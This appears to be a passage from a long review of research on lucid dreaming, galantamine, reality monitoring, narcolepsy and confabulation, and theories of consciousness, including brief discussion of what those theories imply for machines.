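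Other attempts to induce lucid dreams with electrical stimulation have had little success. In 2013, Tadas Stumbrys and colleagues found that a steady current over the prefrontal cortex slightly increased ratings of lucidity, mainly in people who already had frequent lucid dreams. Baird and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it was still unclear whether electrical stimulation could induce lucidity. In 2020, Cloé Blanchette-Carrière and colleagues found that 40 Hz stimulation did not reliably produce more lucid dreams verified by the sleeper's signals than sham stimulation did.

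The evidence for galantamine is stronger. This drug, an Alzheimer's treatment, slows the breakdown of acetylcholine. In 2018, LaBerge, LaMarca and Baird gave 121 people a placebo and two different doses of it, each on a separate night. Participants woke after about four and a half hours of sleep, took a capsule and stayed up for at least half an hour. As they went back to sleep, they practised a mental exercise for recognising dreams.

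| Capsule | Participants reporting a lucid dream | Odds compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 14% | – |
| Galantamine, 4 mg | 27% | 2.29 times |
| Galantamine, 8 mg | 42% | 4.46 times |

The larger effect at the higher dose makes it more likely that galantamine was responsible. However, the participants were keen to have lucid dreams and combined the drug with interrupted sleep and mental practice, so the drug alone might have a much smaller effect. The results also relied mainly on people's own reports, and galantamine can improve dream recall, which may have made lucid dreams easier to report.

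Galantamine raises acetylcholine, which is already high in REM sleep, and does not directly restore noradrenaline or serotonin. This suggests that people can become lucid without first returning to the full chemical state of waking. But acetylcholine acts across much of the brain, so the trial does not show which areas produced the effect.

### Is the prefrontal cortex switched off?

The prefrontal cortex remains active in REM sleep, although researchers often explain the lack of insight in ordinary dreams by saying that it switches off and comes back on when a dreamer becomes lucid. Blood flow falls in some prefrontal areas but does not stop, and it rises in medial prefrontal areas. *A narrative review on the neurobiology of lucid dreaming* still lists increased activity in the outer and lower middle parts of the prefrontal cortex as a feature of lucidity.

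A more careful claim is that reduced activity in the anterior and outer prefrontal cortex makes insight less likely. Some evidence supports this. Waking people use the anterior prefrontal cortex when they assess their own thoughts, and damage to it can leave patients unable to judge their own abilities or symptoms. The same area became more active in Dresler's lucid dreamer. But activity in that person's parietal lobes changed too, and PET studies found low blood flow in both regions during REM sleep. A change in a network of frontal and parietal areas fits the evidence at least as well as a failure of the prefrontal cortex alone.

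If low prefrontal activity removed reflective thought in general, choices and self-reflection should be rarer in ordinary dreams than Kahan and LaBerge found. The low activity might instead weaken a narrower ability, such as comparing the dream scene with what one knows about one's life, but the PET studies did not test this.

A stronger test would use fMRI to record a group of people as they became lucid, with no other task, and compare them with ordinary dreamers who were equally active and made similar eye movements. Frontal activity might help cause people to recognise that they are dreaming if it rose before they did so, but would more likely reflect what they did with that knowledge if it rose only afterwards.

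## How waking people tell perception from imagination, and when they fail

Waking people sometimes mistake something they imagined for something they saw, which is a smaller version of the mistake dreamers make. Experimenters can question waking people about it, but they can rarely ask an ordinary dreamer why a scene seems real. People normally avoid the mistake through reality monitoring, which means judging whether they perceived something or imagined it. They do this with current experiences, as when they wonder whether they really heard a knock, and with memories, as when they wonder whether they locked the door or only thought about it.

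### Why imagined and real things need sorting

When people imagine a set of lines, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes responds much as it does when they see the lines. *How our brain distinguishes imagination and reality* (2023) mentions dozens of brain-imaging studies that found a similar overlap for shapes, objects and whole scenes. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) discuss recordings from single neurons that also show an overlap. In an area that helps people recognise objects, seeing and imagining shared 40% of the neurons. They think the true overlap is probably larger.

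This overlap is useful. Someone buying a sofa can imagine turning it to see whether it will fit through the front door, but to get the answer right they need what they have learned from seeing and moving real objects. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that a separate system for imagining would need its own copy of all that knowledge, which would be wasteful. Copying a single image would not be enough, because it would not show how the sofa would look as it turned. Imagining with the system used for seeing avoids this duplication, but activity in that system then does not show whether the sofa is in the room.

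Lack of detail and a sense of control could each help people recognize that a scene is imagined, but neither cue is fully reliable. Imagined scenes usually lack some detail, though people can imagine some things in great detail. People usually produce these scenes on purpose, but images can also come to mind unbidden, and paying attention to a real object takes control too. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea therefore think that people weigh several cues, with weights that depend on the task.

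### Perky's wall and the sorting of memories

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a particular spot on a wall. Without telling them, she projected dim pictures of the same objects onto that spot. All of them took the pictures for their own mental images, which is the opposite of a dreamer's mistake of taking imagined things for real ones.

Later experiments gave mixed results. According to *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Segal and Fusella found that imagining made people worse at detecting a real stimulus, particularly when the imagined and real stimuli involved the same sense, while Farah and Smith found that it could help. Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined* (2023) suggests that the results may differ partly because some of the experiments tested each person many times, and people who guess the purpose of a test tend to change their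 answers.

People also have to tell perception from imagination when they remember. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that a memory carries no label for its source, so people judge the source from the memory's qualities. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more about where and when the events happened, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People can also check whether a memory fits with what else they know.

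On this account, a well-remembered dream should be easy to mistake for a real event, because it is full of sights and places and the dreamer made no effort to produce it. People can usually tell it was a dream because it doesn't fit their lives. The woman who dreamt of her grandmother's kitchen, for example, knows once she is awake that her grandmother is dead.

*Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task* looked for brain activity that accompanies such judgements. Sixteen people read the names of objects and pictured each one. After half of the names, they also saw a photograph. Later, in a scanner, they read the names again and said whether they had seen a photograph. Activity in visual areas, including the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain, was associated with believing they had seen one, whether or not they were right.

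### Adding an image to a faint pattern

People who know that real pictures may appear will look for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by testing each person only once. Their participants watched flickering noise on a screen and imagined stripes tilted to the left or right. After each trial, they rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, faint stripes slowly appeared in the noise, with the imagined tilt for 146 people and the opposite tilt for 126. The researchers then asked whether there had really been stripes on the screen.

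They compared three ideas about how imagining and seeing might interact, each of which predicts different answers.

| Idea | How often people judge matching stripes real, compared with opposite ones | Vividness of the image when they judge matching stripes real |
|---|---|---|
| The two stay separate | Equally often | No different |
| Imagining suppresses matching input, as Perky's result suggests | Less often | Lower |
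| The two add together | More often | Higher |

The results were consistent with the idea that imagination and perception add together. People judged the stripes real 41% of the time when the stripes matched what they were imagining, and 25% of the time when they did not. When the stripes matched, people who judged them real rated the vividness of their mental image at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had only imagined the stripes.

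Some people might have mistakenly rated the stripes on the screen instead of their mental image. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran a second experiment with 339 people in which no stripes appeared. Forty of them (about 12%) still reported real stripes, and they rated their mental images as more vivid than the others did (2.8 against 2.29).

The gap between 41% and 25% may be too large, because the researchers excluded 36 people from the first experiment for reporting stripes with the wrong tilt. In the group that saw the opposite tilt to the one they imagined, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so some of those excluded may have mistaken their own image for real stripes. Counting them would raise the 25%. The vividness results for matching stripes and the second experiment do not depend on this comparison.

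Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that people judge something real when the combined strength of imagining and seeing passes a threshold. They suggest that Perky's participants had a higher threshold. Moving images were rare in 1910, so people had little reason to suspect that a picture on the wall came from outside their own minds. Perky's result could also have been a fluke, because her study was small.

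People whose images had been vivid on earlier trials were more likely to report stripes when none appeared, as the model predicts. But they were also more likely to dismiss real stripes that matched their image, even though a vivid image should have strengthened the combined signal. The two findings are compatible only if people set their own thresholds and those with vivid imagery find it hard to choose a good one.

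Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested whether people realise that imagining affects what they report. In two experiments with 102 and 111 people, participants looked for stripes over many trials, sometimes while imagining them, and rated their confidence each time. Imagining matching stripes again made people more likely to report that real ones were present, even though they now knew that real stripes appeared only half the time. Their confidence shifted along with their answers, so they were no less sure of the reports that imagining had influenced. When asked at the end, people showed some general understanding of the effect, but this understanding was unrelated to how well their confidence tracked the effect on individual trials.

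### The fusiform gyrus and the anterior insula

Dijkstra then led a brain-scanner version of the experiment, published in 2025 as *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, 26 people looked for diagonal lines in noise while imagining lines with the same or the opposite tilt. Real lines were present half the time. People reported seeing lines more often when they imagined the same tilt they were looking for, even when the screen showed only noise. Imagined lines also seemed more vivid when matching real lines were present.

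Activity in the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain reflected the combined strength of the mental image and the real lines, and its variation from trial to trial predicted when people would confuse the two. The anterior insula, a region folded deep between the frontal and temporal lobes, was part of a network whose activity reflected the yes-or-no judgement. Dijkstra and colleagues propose that the fusiform gyrus produces a "reality signal" and that the anterior insula compares it with a threshold. Some theorists hold that this kind of monitoring makes an experience conscious.

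The scans cannot show that fusiform activity causes the judgement. In Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, Dijkstra says her team plans to stimulate the region to see whether this makes things seem more or less real, but that doing so is technically very difficult. Brain injuries offer some independent evidence that the region matters for imagery. Mass General Brigham's *Exploring the Neural Basis of Visual Imagination* reports that injuries that caused aphantasia were all connected to one part of the fusiform gyrus. That would explain why these patients cannot form images, but not how other people tell images from real things.

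Strength may also not be the only information available. Fleming and Dijkstra note that a computer could distinguish seen from imagined objects using only a few neurons from the object-recognition area. It is unclear whether the computer relied on the pattern of activity or only the amount. If it used the pattern, people might be able to use it too.

An older objection is that a vivid image need not seem real. David Hume held that people take lively appearances for real and faint ones for imaginary, which his critic Thomas Reid thought was nonsense. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper on Perky's effect, partly supports Reid's objection, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects and move their images at will. It redefines "strength" as a mixture of vividness, plausibility, controllability and anything else that helps separate images from real things. This makes the threshold model more believable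 but harder to test, because almost any result could then count as a difference in strength.

### The threshold model with numbers

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a signal's strength varies from moment to moment around its average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This variation is the noise. A person judges something real whenever the strength exceeds a threshold of 2.

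An image with an average strength of 1 must be one standard deviation stronger than usual to pass, which happens 16% of the time. A more vivid image, with an average strength of 1.8, needs to be only 0.2 standard deviations stronger, so it passes 42% of the time. The last column shows the results when the threshold falls to 1.

| Signal | Average strength | Judged real, threshold 2 | Judged real, threshold 1 |
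|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen or imagined | 0 | 2% | 16% |
| Weaker image | 1 | 16% | 50% |
| More vivid image | 1.8 | 42% | 79% |
| Clearly visible object | 3 | 84% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold lets the weaker image pass half the time without making it more vivid. The person also misses fewer real objects, but more often reports something when nothing is there. No threshold prevents both kinds of mistake if images and real objects overlap in strength.

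If someone imagines stripes at a strength of 1 while looking at faint real stripes of strength 1, the two add up to an average of 2. With the threshold at 2 and the same noise, they judge the stripes real 50% of the time, compared with 16% when they only imagine the stripes or only look at them.

### Whether the model could explain dreams

The table suggests that a dream could seem real either because it produces stronger signals than waking imagination does or because sleep lowers the threshold. Both explanations are conjectures, because these experiments tested only awake people.

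Some indirect evidence supports the idea of stronger signals in dreams. Higher visual areas receive more blood in REM sleep than in waking, and lucid dreamers' eyes follow a dreamed thumb as smoothly as a real one. But some dream scenes lack the colour and detail of real ones and still seem real at the time.

A lower threshold would explain why even a sketchy scene is convincing. Parts of the prefrontal cortex are less active in REM sleep, but nobody has shown that these parts set the threshold. The 2025 study implicated the anterior insula. A lower threshold also doesn't easily explain the woman whose eyes jumped when she imagined the moving thumb during a lucid dream. If almost any image passed for real, picturing the thumb should have been the same as seeing it. But she was one lucid dreamer, and ordinary dreamers may have lower thresholds.

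Dreams may also seem real because ordinary dreamers rarely choose what happens next. This lack of control could make a dream seem real even without stronger signals or a lower threshold. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a plan to test whether people judge something real when the signal is strong and their control over it is low. If control matters, dreams should seem less real to lucid dreamers who can change the scene at will. According to *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams*, even lucid dreams seem to happen here and now, although the dreamers know that they are in bed. Comparing lucid dreams that people control with those they only watch would help test this explanation.

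### When people with narcolepsy remember dreams as real

Some people remember a dream after waking and believe that it happened. For *Delusional confusion of dreaming and reality in narcolepsy* (2014), Donjacour, Wamsley and colleagues interviewed 46 people with narcolepsy and cataplexy and 41 healthy people of similar age. They asked whether participants had ever been unsure if something was real or from a dream. They counted only cases in which the person was fully awake and could describe an example in detail, and left out the brief confusion that often comes with waking up.

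By this definition, 83% of the people with narcolepsy had confused a dream with reality, compared with 15% of the others. Only two of the healthy participants had done so more than once in their lives. Of the 17 patients who came for a second interview, about two thirds confused dreams with reality at least once a week.

One man dreamt that a girl had drowned in a nearby lake and asked his wife to turn on the local news to see the report. A woman felt guilty about an affair until she met the man and realised that they had not seen each other for years. Another patient telephoned about funeral arrangements for someone who was still alive. Some of these beliefs lasted for days or weeks. Patients seem to have given them up only when they met contrary evidence, which suggests that a false memory can persist after someone is back in normal contact with the world if nothing contradicts it.

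Vivid dreams might explain why patients confuse dreams with reality, since as a group they rated their dreams as more vivid and emotional than the healthy participants rated theirs. But among the patients, dream vividness did not differ clearly between those who had been confused and those who had not. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because only about eight patients had never been confused. Donjacour and colleagues suggest that narcolepsy may instead cause the brain to store dreams more like waking events. People with this form of narcolepsy have lost cells that help keep sleep and waking separate, so their brains might form unusually strong memories during REM sleep.

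*Narcolepsy and emotional experience* notes that people with narcolepsy also have more lucid dreams than other people. In *The burden of narcolepsy symptoms from patients’ perspective*, patients described struggling to separate dreams from real events, while one man had so many vivid dreams that he had learned to control them. Narcolepsy can therefore accompany both greater awareness of dreaming during a dream and more difficulty telling memories of dreams from memories of real events afterwards. This would be surprising if both depended on a single ability, though the studies do not show how often the two occur in the same person.

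### Memories from the wrong time

Damage to the lower, middle part of the frontal lobes can lead people to confabulate, or describe false or misplaced memories that they sincerely believe. In 2005, Armin Schnider and colleagues described a 63-year-old former psychiatrist who had bled from an artery in this region. She thought that she was 50 and in hospital for a leg operation she had actually had 15 years earlier, or that she was a member of staff. She described visits from her mother, who had been dead for 13 years.

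This resembles the kitchen dream, in which the dead grandmother is alive and the dreamer is still at school, but the patient was awake and could see the hospital. Her case shows that people can be in normal contact with their surroundings and still be wrong about their own lives. The threshold model does not explain her mistake well, because some of what she remembered had really happened. Schnider attributes such errors to the failure of a rapid filter, in the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, that normally checks whether a memory applies to the present.

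In 2014, Philip Corlett and colleagues tested this filter in healthy people who differed in how aware they were of their dreams. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw a series of line drawings and said which had already appeared *in that round*. The same drawings came back in every round, so people had to ignore familiarity from earlier rounds. From 57 volunteers, the researchers compared 18 who scored high on a questionnaire about dream awareness with 13 who scored low.

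The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they distinguished repeated drawings from new ones. The people with high dream awareness were more willing to call a drawing a repeat, and Corlett and colleagues linked this to the errors of patients who confabulate. The blog post *lucidity and confabulations* (2019) argues that the result contradicts the sensible prediction, that people who notice they are dreaming would do better on such a test, and that much of the discussion explains the result after the fact. The researchers' introduction does give reasons to expect either result, including evidence that lucid dreamers tend to mix fantasy and reality while awake.

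People can be readier to answer yes without having a worse memory. The questionnaire also asked about dream recall and control, so people in the high-awareness group did not necessarily have lucid dreams. Every drawing had really been on the screen, so participants had to judge whether it appeared in this round or an earlier one, not whether they had seen or imagined it.

### Hallucinations with and without insight

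A person who hallucinates while awake mistakes something their own brain produced for part of the world. In the threshold model, this could happen because the signal is too strong or the threshold is too low. Dijkstra suspects that the threshold is too low in schizophrenia, because studies have linked the disorder to abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula.

A 2016 study of hearing, described by Scientific American, resembles the experiments with stripes. Healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those more prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one. Brain structure may matter too. Vice's *Narcoleptics can have a hard time telling dreams from reality* reports that people with a less pronounced paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the frontal lobe, have more hallucinations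 and are worse at telling imagined events from real ones.

Patients can know that they are hallucinating. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who are losing their sight see things that are not there but generally realise this. This resembles a lucid dream, and if both depended on the same kind of insight, people who were more lucid about their dreams should also be more lucid about their hallucinations. *To be or not to be hallucinating* describes the only study to have explicitly investigated lucid dreaming in patients with schizophrenia or psychotic bipolar disorder. These patients had lucid dreams about as often as other people, but those who were more lucid about their dreams were not more lucid about their hallucinations. The researchers called their results preliminary.

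### Sleep paralysis and false awakenings

In sleep paralysis, a person is awake but has the slack muscles of REM sleep, usually while falling asleep or waking up. *Narcolepsy and rapid eye movement sleep* reports it in 59% of people with narcolepsy type 1, the form with cataplexy, and 28% of those with type 2. Hallucinations on falling asleep or waking affect about 80% of people with type 1 and 40% of those with type 2. These hallucinations often involve several senses, while those in psychosis mainly involve hearing.

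According to *Narcolepsy as an immune-associated hypothalamic encephalopathy*, these hallucinations often blend into the person's real surroundings, and some people sense a presence in the room or believe that someone is attacking them. This may be especially convincing to a person who correctly believes that they are awake, because everything else around them is as it should be. Most patients recognise the experience as a hallucination once they have fully woken up.

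In a false awakening, the dreamer correctly concludes that the intruder was not real but wrongly believes that the bedroom is. An ordinary bedroom gives them little reason for doubt, since people expect to wake up in one. Because they believe they have just woken up, they can also dismiss anything odd that happened before as a dream. This may be why lucid dreamers in the study by Erlacher and colleagues came to believe they had woken up.

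### Judging a pattern and knowing that one is awake

The people who looked for stripes knew that they were awake and where they were. They trusted their surroundings, including the screen, and were unsure only about the faint stripes. A dreamer who wonders whether a kitchen is real has no trusted surroundings to compare it with, because everything else in the dream comes from the same source. The researchers also asked participants directly whether the stripes were real, while ordinary dreamers seldom ask themselves whether what they see is real.

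The strength of an experience is also a poor guide to whether one is awake. Someone lying in a dark, quiet room sees and hears almost nothing but usually knows they are awake, while a lucid dreamer may see a bright street and know they are asleep. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming use lucid dreams to illustrate the difference between experiencing something as real and knowing whether it is. Their experiments show that waking people judging stripes can go wrong in both respects, but they do not show that either error causes the other.

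To know that they are awake, people probably rely more on whether the present fits what they know, such as where they were an hour ago and what is possible. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagined a pink elephant very vividly would probably still not think it was real, because pink elephants do not exist. Her team is now testing the effect of context. The wet leaves in the kitchen drawers should have seemed just as suspicious, but the dreamer found them normal. This suggests that she failed to use what she knew about kitchens, more than that the leaves were too vivid to doubt.

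## Theories of the difference and what each says about machines

Theorists disagree about why the dreamer failed to use what she knew about kitchens. Her brain chemistry may have kept her from reflecting, her senses may have had too little influence to correct her, or she may have been unable to reach the memories she needed. Most of the theories behind these explanations were developed to explain why people have experiences at all, so they may explain why the kitchen appeared to her but not why she believed in it. Each theory also involves a mechanism that engineers might copy, so each has consequences for machines.

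### Hobson's three-axis model

Allan Hobson's AIM model places every state of mind on three axes. *Activation* is how active the brain is. *Input source* is whether the information the brain processes comes from the senses or from within. *Modulation* is the balance between acetylcholine and a group of brain chemicals that includes noradrenaline and serotonin.

| State | Activation | Input source | Chemical mode |
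|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | High | The senses | Plenty of noradrenaline and serotonin |
| NREM sleep | Lower | Weak from either source | Less of all of them |
| REM sleep | High | The brain itself | Mostly acetylcholine |
| Lucid dream | High | Mostly the brain itself | Between REM sleep and waking |

The last row is the most speculative. *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry* describes lucid dreaming as a hybrid of waking and REM sleep, but researchers have not measured the chemistry of a lucid dreamer's brain.

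Hobson combined the model with a distinction between two levels of consciousness. Primary consciousness consists of perception and emotion, and most mammals probably have it. Secondary consciousness adds self-reflection, abstract thought and deliberate control, and he thought it depended on language. On his account, dreamers keep primary consciousness but largely lose secondary consciousness, which returns when the brain's chemical mode changes on waking. He also suggested that REM sleep before birth gives the brain a simple built-in model of a world, and that waking consciousness develops from it.

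The near silence of the noradrenaline and serotonin cells in REM sleep supports the model. One of Hobson's own dreams counts against a sharp division between the two levels. Hobson, Hong and Friston (2014), in *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, describe a 2011 dream in which Hobson had arranged several killings and began to fear the police. He worked out that he could take a rifle apart and hide the pieces, then realised that the police would look under the mattresses. Yet in the same paper they call logical inference in dreams virtually impossible. Their explanation is that his frontal lobes probably became more active at that point, but nobody was recording his brain.

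*The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* criticizes Hobson's theories for treating REM sleep and dreaming as the same thing. People also dream in NREM sleep, and a model that explains dreams by the chemistry of REM sleep needs a further explanation for those dreams.

A computer can copy the three axes. Mikawa, Chen and Fujisawa (2020), in *Face Memorization Using AIM Model for Mobile Robot*, used a mathematical version of the model to control a wheeled robot that learns people's faces. When nobody is around, the robot alternates between an "NREM" state, in which most of its programs slow down, and a "REM" state, in which it retrains on stored pictures. It still checks its camera about once a second, and a face wakes it. The robot's chemical mode is a number that sets how often a program runs. Whether such a number can replace the brain's chemistry depends on whether noradrenaline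 matters only for its effect on signals in the brain or also for being a chemical in a living cell. The model is consistent with either view.

### Predictive processing

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. In the modern version, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions. It also estimates how reliable each source of input is and gives more weight to errors from reliable sources. Theorists call this weight *precision*.

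The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the brain expects a sound with a loudness of 10 and the ears report 20. In a waking person, the expectation has a weight of 1 and the signal a weight of 4. The brain's estimate is the weighted average:

(1 × 10 + 4 × 20) ÷ (1 + 4) = 90 ÷ 5 = 18

The person hears something close to the real sound. In sleep, the weight of the signal falls to 0.05:

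(1 × 10 + 0.05 × 20) ÷ (1 + 0.05) = 11 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 10.5

The signal from the ears is the same 20, but the sleeper's estimate hardly moves from what the brain expected. A much stronger signal can still affect it. A signal of 100 raises the estimate to about 14.3, which is one way to picture a loud alarm getting into a dream.

Hobson and Friston (2012), in *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, propose that the loss of noradrenaline and related chemicals causes this change in weight. They also use the change to explain why sleepers lie still. On their theory, a movement begins as a prediction of how the body is about to feel, and the muscles then make the prediction true. If errors from the body have almost no weight, a dreamer can predict the feeling of running without moving their legs. They think the eyes still move because errors about eye position still get through.

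On this view, waking adds correction by the senses. Hobson and Friston imagine a farmer who dreams of his farm, which looks like no farm he has ever seen. He accepts it as his own because nothing from his senses contradicts it. If he misremembered his barn while awake, he would see the mistake when he looked at the barn.

The findings of Hayat and colleagues fit this account, since sounds produced a nearly normal response in the first auditory area of the sleeping cortex but a much weaker one in later areas. A strong version of the theory, in which sleepers register no sensory surprises at all, conflicts with the finding that a sleeper's brain reacts when a sentence has a senseless ending.

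Weak senses also do not explain why the wet leaves seemed normal, because the leaves conflicted with the dreamer's knowledge of kitchens, not with anything she was sensing. Hobson and Friston think that in sleep the brain gives *more* weight to errors at higher levels, where one would expect such a conflict to register. They admit that dreams ought to be more surprising than they are, and suggest that poor memory may be part of the reason. So the theory explains sensory disconnection well, but another theory is needed to explain why the dreamer had no doubts.

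Computers can easily weight signals by their reliability. A phone does so when it combines a satellite reading with its own predicted position. Few people would conclude that the phone experiences its location, so a theory of consciousness based on prediction needs further conditions. Hobson and colleagues emphasise a model of oneself as an agent in the world. This is harder to build, but a program could still have one.

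### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed a version based on the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run at once without awareness and compete for a workspace that holds very little. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to the whole system, so the person can remember it, describe it and act on it, and this availability makes the information conscious. In the brain version, a network linking frontal and parietal areas with the rest of the cortex makes the information available.

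Dreams have a workspace too, but memories and associations fill most of it. During waking, input from the senses competes strongly with them. In the kitchen dream, the alarm entered the workspace only after it had become a phone, and the thought "I am asleep" never entered it. The theory describes that failure but doesn't explain why this thought is so regularly kept out when worries about a passport enter so easily.

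Lucid dreamers who answered sums provide some support, because a single question reached their reasoning, eye movements and often later memory. PET scans provide evidence against the brain version, since they showed lower blood flow in parts of the frontal and parietal network during REM sleep, when experience can be vivid. However, the network may still be active enough to function.

A large 2025 test by the Cogitate Consortium on 256 waking people also challenged the theory. The brain version predicts a burst of activity when a picture disappears and the contents of the workspace have to change, but the researchers mostly did not find it.

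Since a workspace is a way of sharing information, software could have one. In 2024 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that, if the theory is true, some programs built around language models already come close to meeting its conditions for consciousness.

### Higher-order theories and reality monitoring

According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious when a person has a suitable thought about being in it. Someone consciously sees leaves if they see leaves and also think that they are seeing them, though they do not usually notice this thought. On this theory, dreamers must have such thoughts too, because dreams are conscious. People who are awake have further and more accurate thoughts, such as "I am seeing this because it is in front of me".

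Hakwan Lau's theory, *perceptual reality monitoring*, is closely related. Lau proposes that a mechanism in the front of the brain automatically classifies activity in the sensory areas as reflecting the world, the person's own imagination or noise. When it classifies the activity as reflecting the world, the person consciously perceives something as really there. The classification is wrong in dreams and usually right in waking.

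The experiments with imagined stripes fit such a mechanism. Lucid dreams are harder for it to explain, because a dreamed street still looks real to a dreamer who knows that it is not. Lau can reply that the automatic judgement is separate from what a person believes, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the mechanism makes the same mistake in lucid and ordinary dreams, so something else must account for state awareness.

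A program can represent its own states, and engineers already train networks to tell real pictures from generated ones. In 2017 Dehaene, Lau and Sid Kouider argued that a machine with both a workspace and the ability to monitor itself would *behave* as though it were conscious. They took this as good reason to think that consciousness is nothing more than computation, a conclusion their opponents reject.

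### Sebastián's argument from dreams

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes having an experience from having access to it, which means being able to use it in reasoning, action and speech. He has argued, based on experiments with briefly shown pictures, that people see more than they can hold in mind and report. Defenders of access-based theories interpret the same experiments differently. *Dreams* (2014) proposes dreams as a way to resolve this disagreement.

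Sebastián, in *Not a HOT Dream*, sets out the argument against higher-order thought theories and any others that tie experience to access. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that experience depends on the access that allows people to report it.
2. For vision, that access depends on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the outer side of the frontal lobe.
3. So people cannot have visual experiences without that area.
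4. People have visual experiences in REM dreams.
5. In REM sleep the area is deactivated.
6. So people can have visual experiences without it, which contradicts step 3.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 relies on a 2006 experiment by Lau and Richard Passingham. People saw a square or a diamond, followed by a second shape that partly hid it from awareness. They were equally good at naming the first shape at two delays, but at the longer delay they more often said that they had seen it rather than guessed. The main difference in brain activity was an increase in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex at the longer delay. Rosenthal suggested that higher-order thoughts might occur there. Step 5 relies on Maquet's PET study, which found reduced activity in the same area in sleepers who remembered dreams when they woke.

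"Deactivated" here means less active than in waking, and the area could still produce enough higher-order thoughts for a dream. Solms's patients seem to rule this out, because they still dreamed after damage to the outer prefrontal cortex. But people with such damage can also still see things and describe them while awake, so the area is probably not essential for access, in which case step 2 fails.

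In their reply, *Dream experiences and the neural correlates of perceptual consciousness and cognitive access*, Fazekas and Nemeth (2018) develop this point. They argue that access takes more than one form and that scientists do not yet understand its basis in the brain well. A relevant form of access may work without the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and perhaps without the frontal lobes. In that case, neither a quiet prefrontal cortex nor activity at the back of the brain would show that dreamers have experiences without access. They consider white dreams, whose content people cannot report, more promising evidence, but even then someone may have had access to the dream and lost it on waking.

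Sebastián's argument therefore works against a higher-order theory that places the necessary thoughts in that one area, but not against higher-order theories in general. He exempts some versions himself, including one by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. A defender who places the thoughts elsewhere should say where, or the theory becomes very hard to test.

### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi starts from experience, which he takes to be both unified and specific, and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. He argues that the system's parts must affect one another so that the whole does something the parts would not do separately. His theory expresses the extent of this as a number called *phi*.

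For example, if two switches each copy their own last position, phi is zero because separating them would change nothing. If each switch instead copies its partner's last position, phi is above zero because separating them would destroy what determines their next positions. Finding phi for a larger system means comparing the whole with the ways of dividing it, and a brain can be divided in too many ways for anyone to do the full calculation.

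A vivid dream can have as much integrated information as waking experience. According to integrated information theory, waking therefore need not make a person more conscious, though it does make their experience match their surroundings. The theory does little to explain why a dreamer fails to notice that this match is gone.

Magnetic pulses spread widely in waking and REM sleep and die out in NREM sleep, which fits the theory. However, Casali's index does not measure phi, and a workspace theorist would expect much the same result. The Cogitate study counted against integrated information theory too. The theory predicts lasting coordination between areas at the back of the cortex for as long as a person sees something, and the researchers did not find it. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of very simple parts would have more phi than a human brain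 while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and many critics regard that as a reason to reject the theory.

Phi depends on how the hardware is connected, not on which program it runs. Tononi and his colleagues argue that an ordinary computer divides into many small units with almost no integration, so it would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. A machine whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do could be conscious.

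### Memory-based accounts

Domhoff's account of dreaming starts from the default network, a set of brain areas active when people daydream. *The Relationship Between Dreaming and Autonoetic Consciousness* (Domhoff, 2023) combines this account with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's theory that information passes through three levels. The lowest level handles each sense separately. The middle level combines the senses with memory and stores general knowledge about the world and oneself. The highest, in the foremost and outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, represents this material again, which allows people to reflect on themselves. Domhoff thinks dreams come mainly from the middle level.

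Dreamers therefore have *noetic* consciousness, or knowledge of facts, while waking adds *autonoetic* consciousness, the awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a future. This explains why a daydreamer can realise that they are daydreaming and an ordinary dreamer cannot. The brain injuries that can end dreaming support the account, because they affect parts of the default network. Damage to the primary visual cortex or the amygdala does not end dreaming.

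The kitchen dream fits less neatly than it first seems. The dreamer recognized her grandmother but did not remember that the grandmother had died, which looks like general knowledge without memory of events. But the death is also a fact, as is the dreamer's age, and she should have known both if factual memory worked normally in dreams. Domhoff cautions that his theory's fit with LeDoux's does not show that either is correct.

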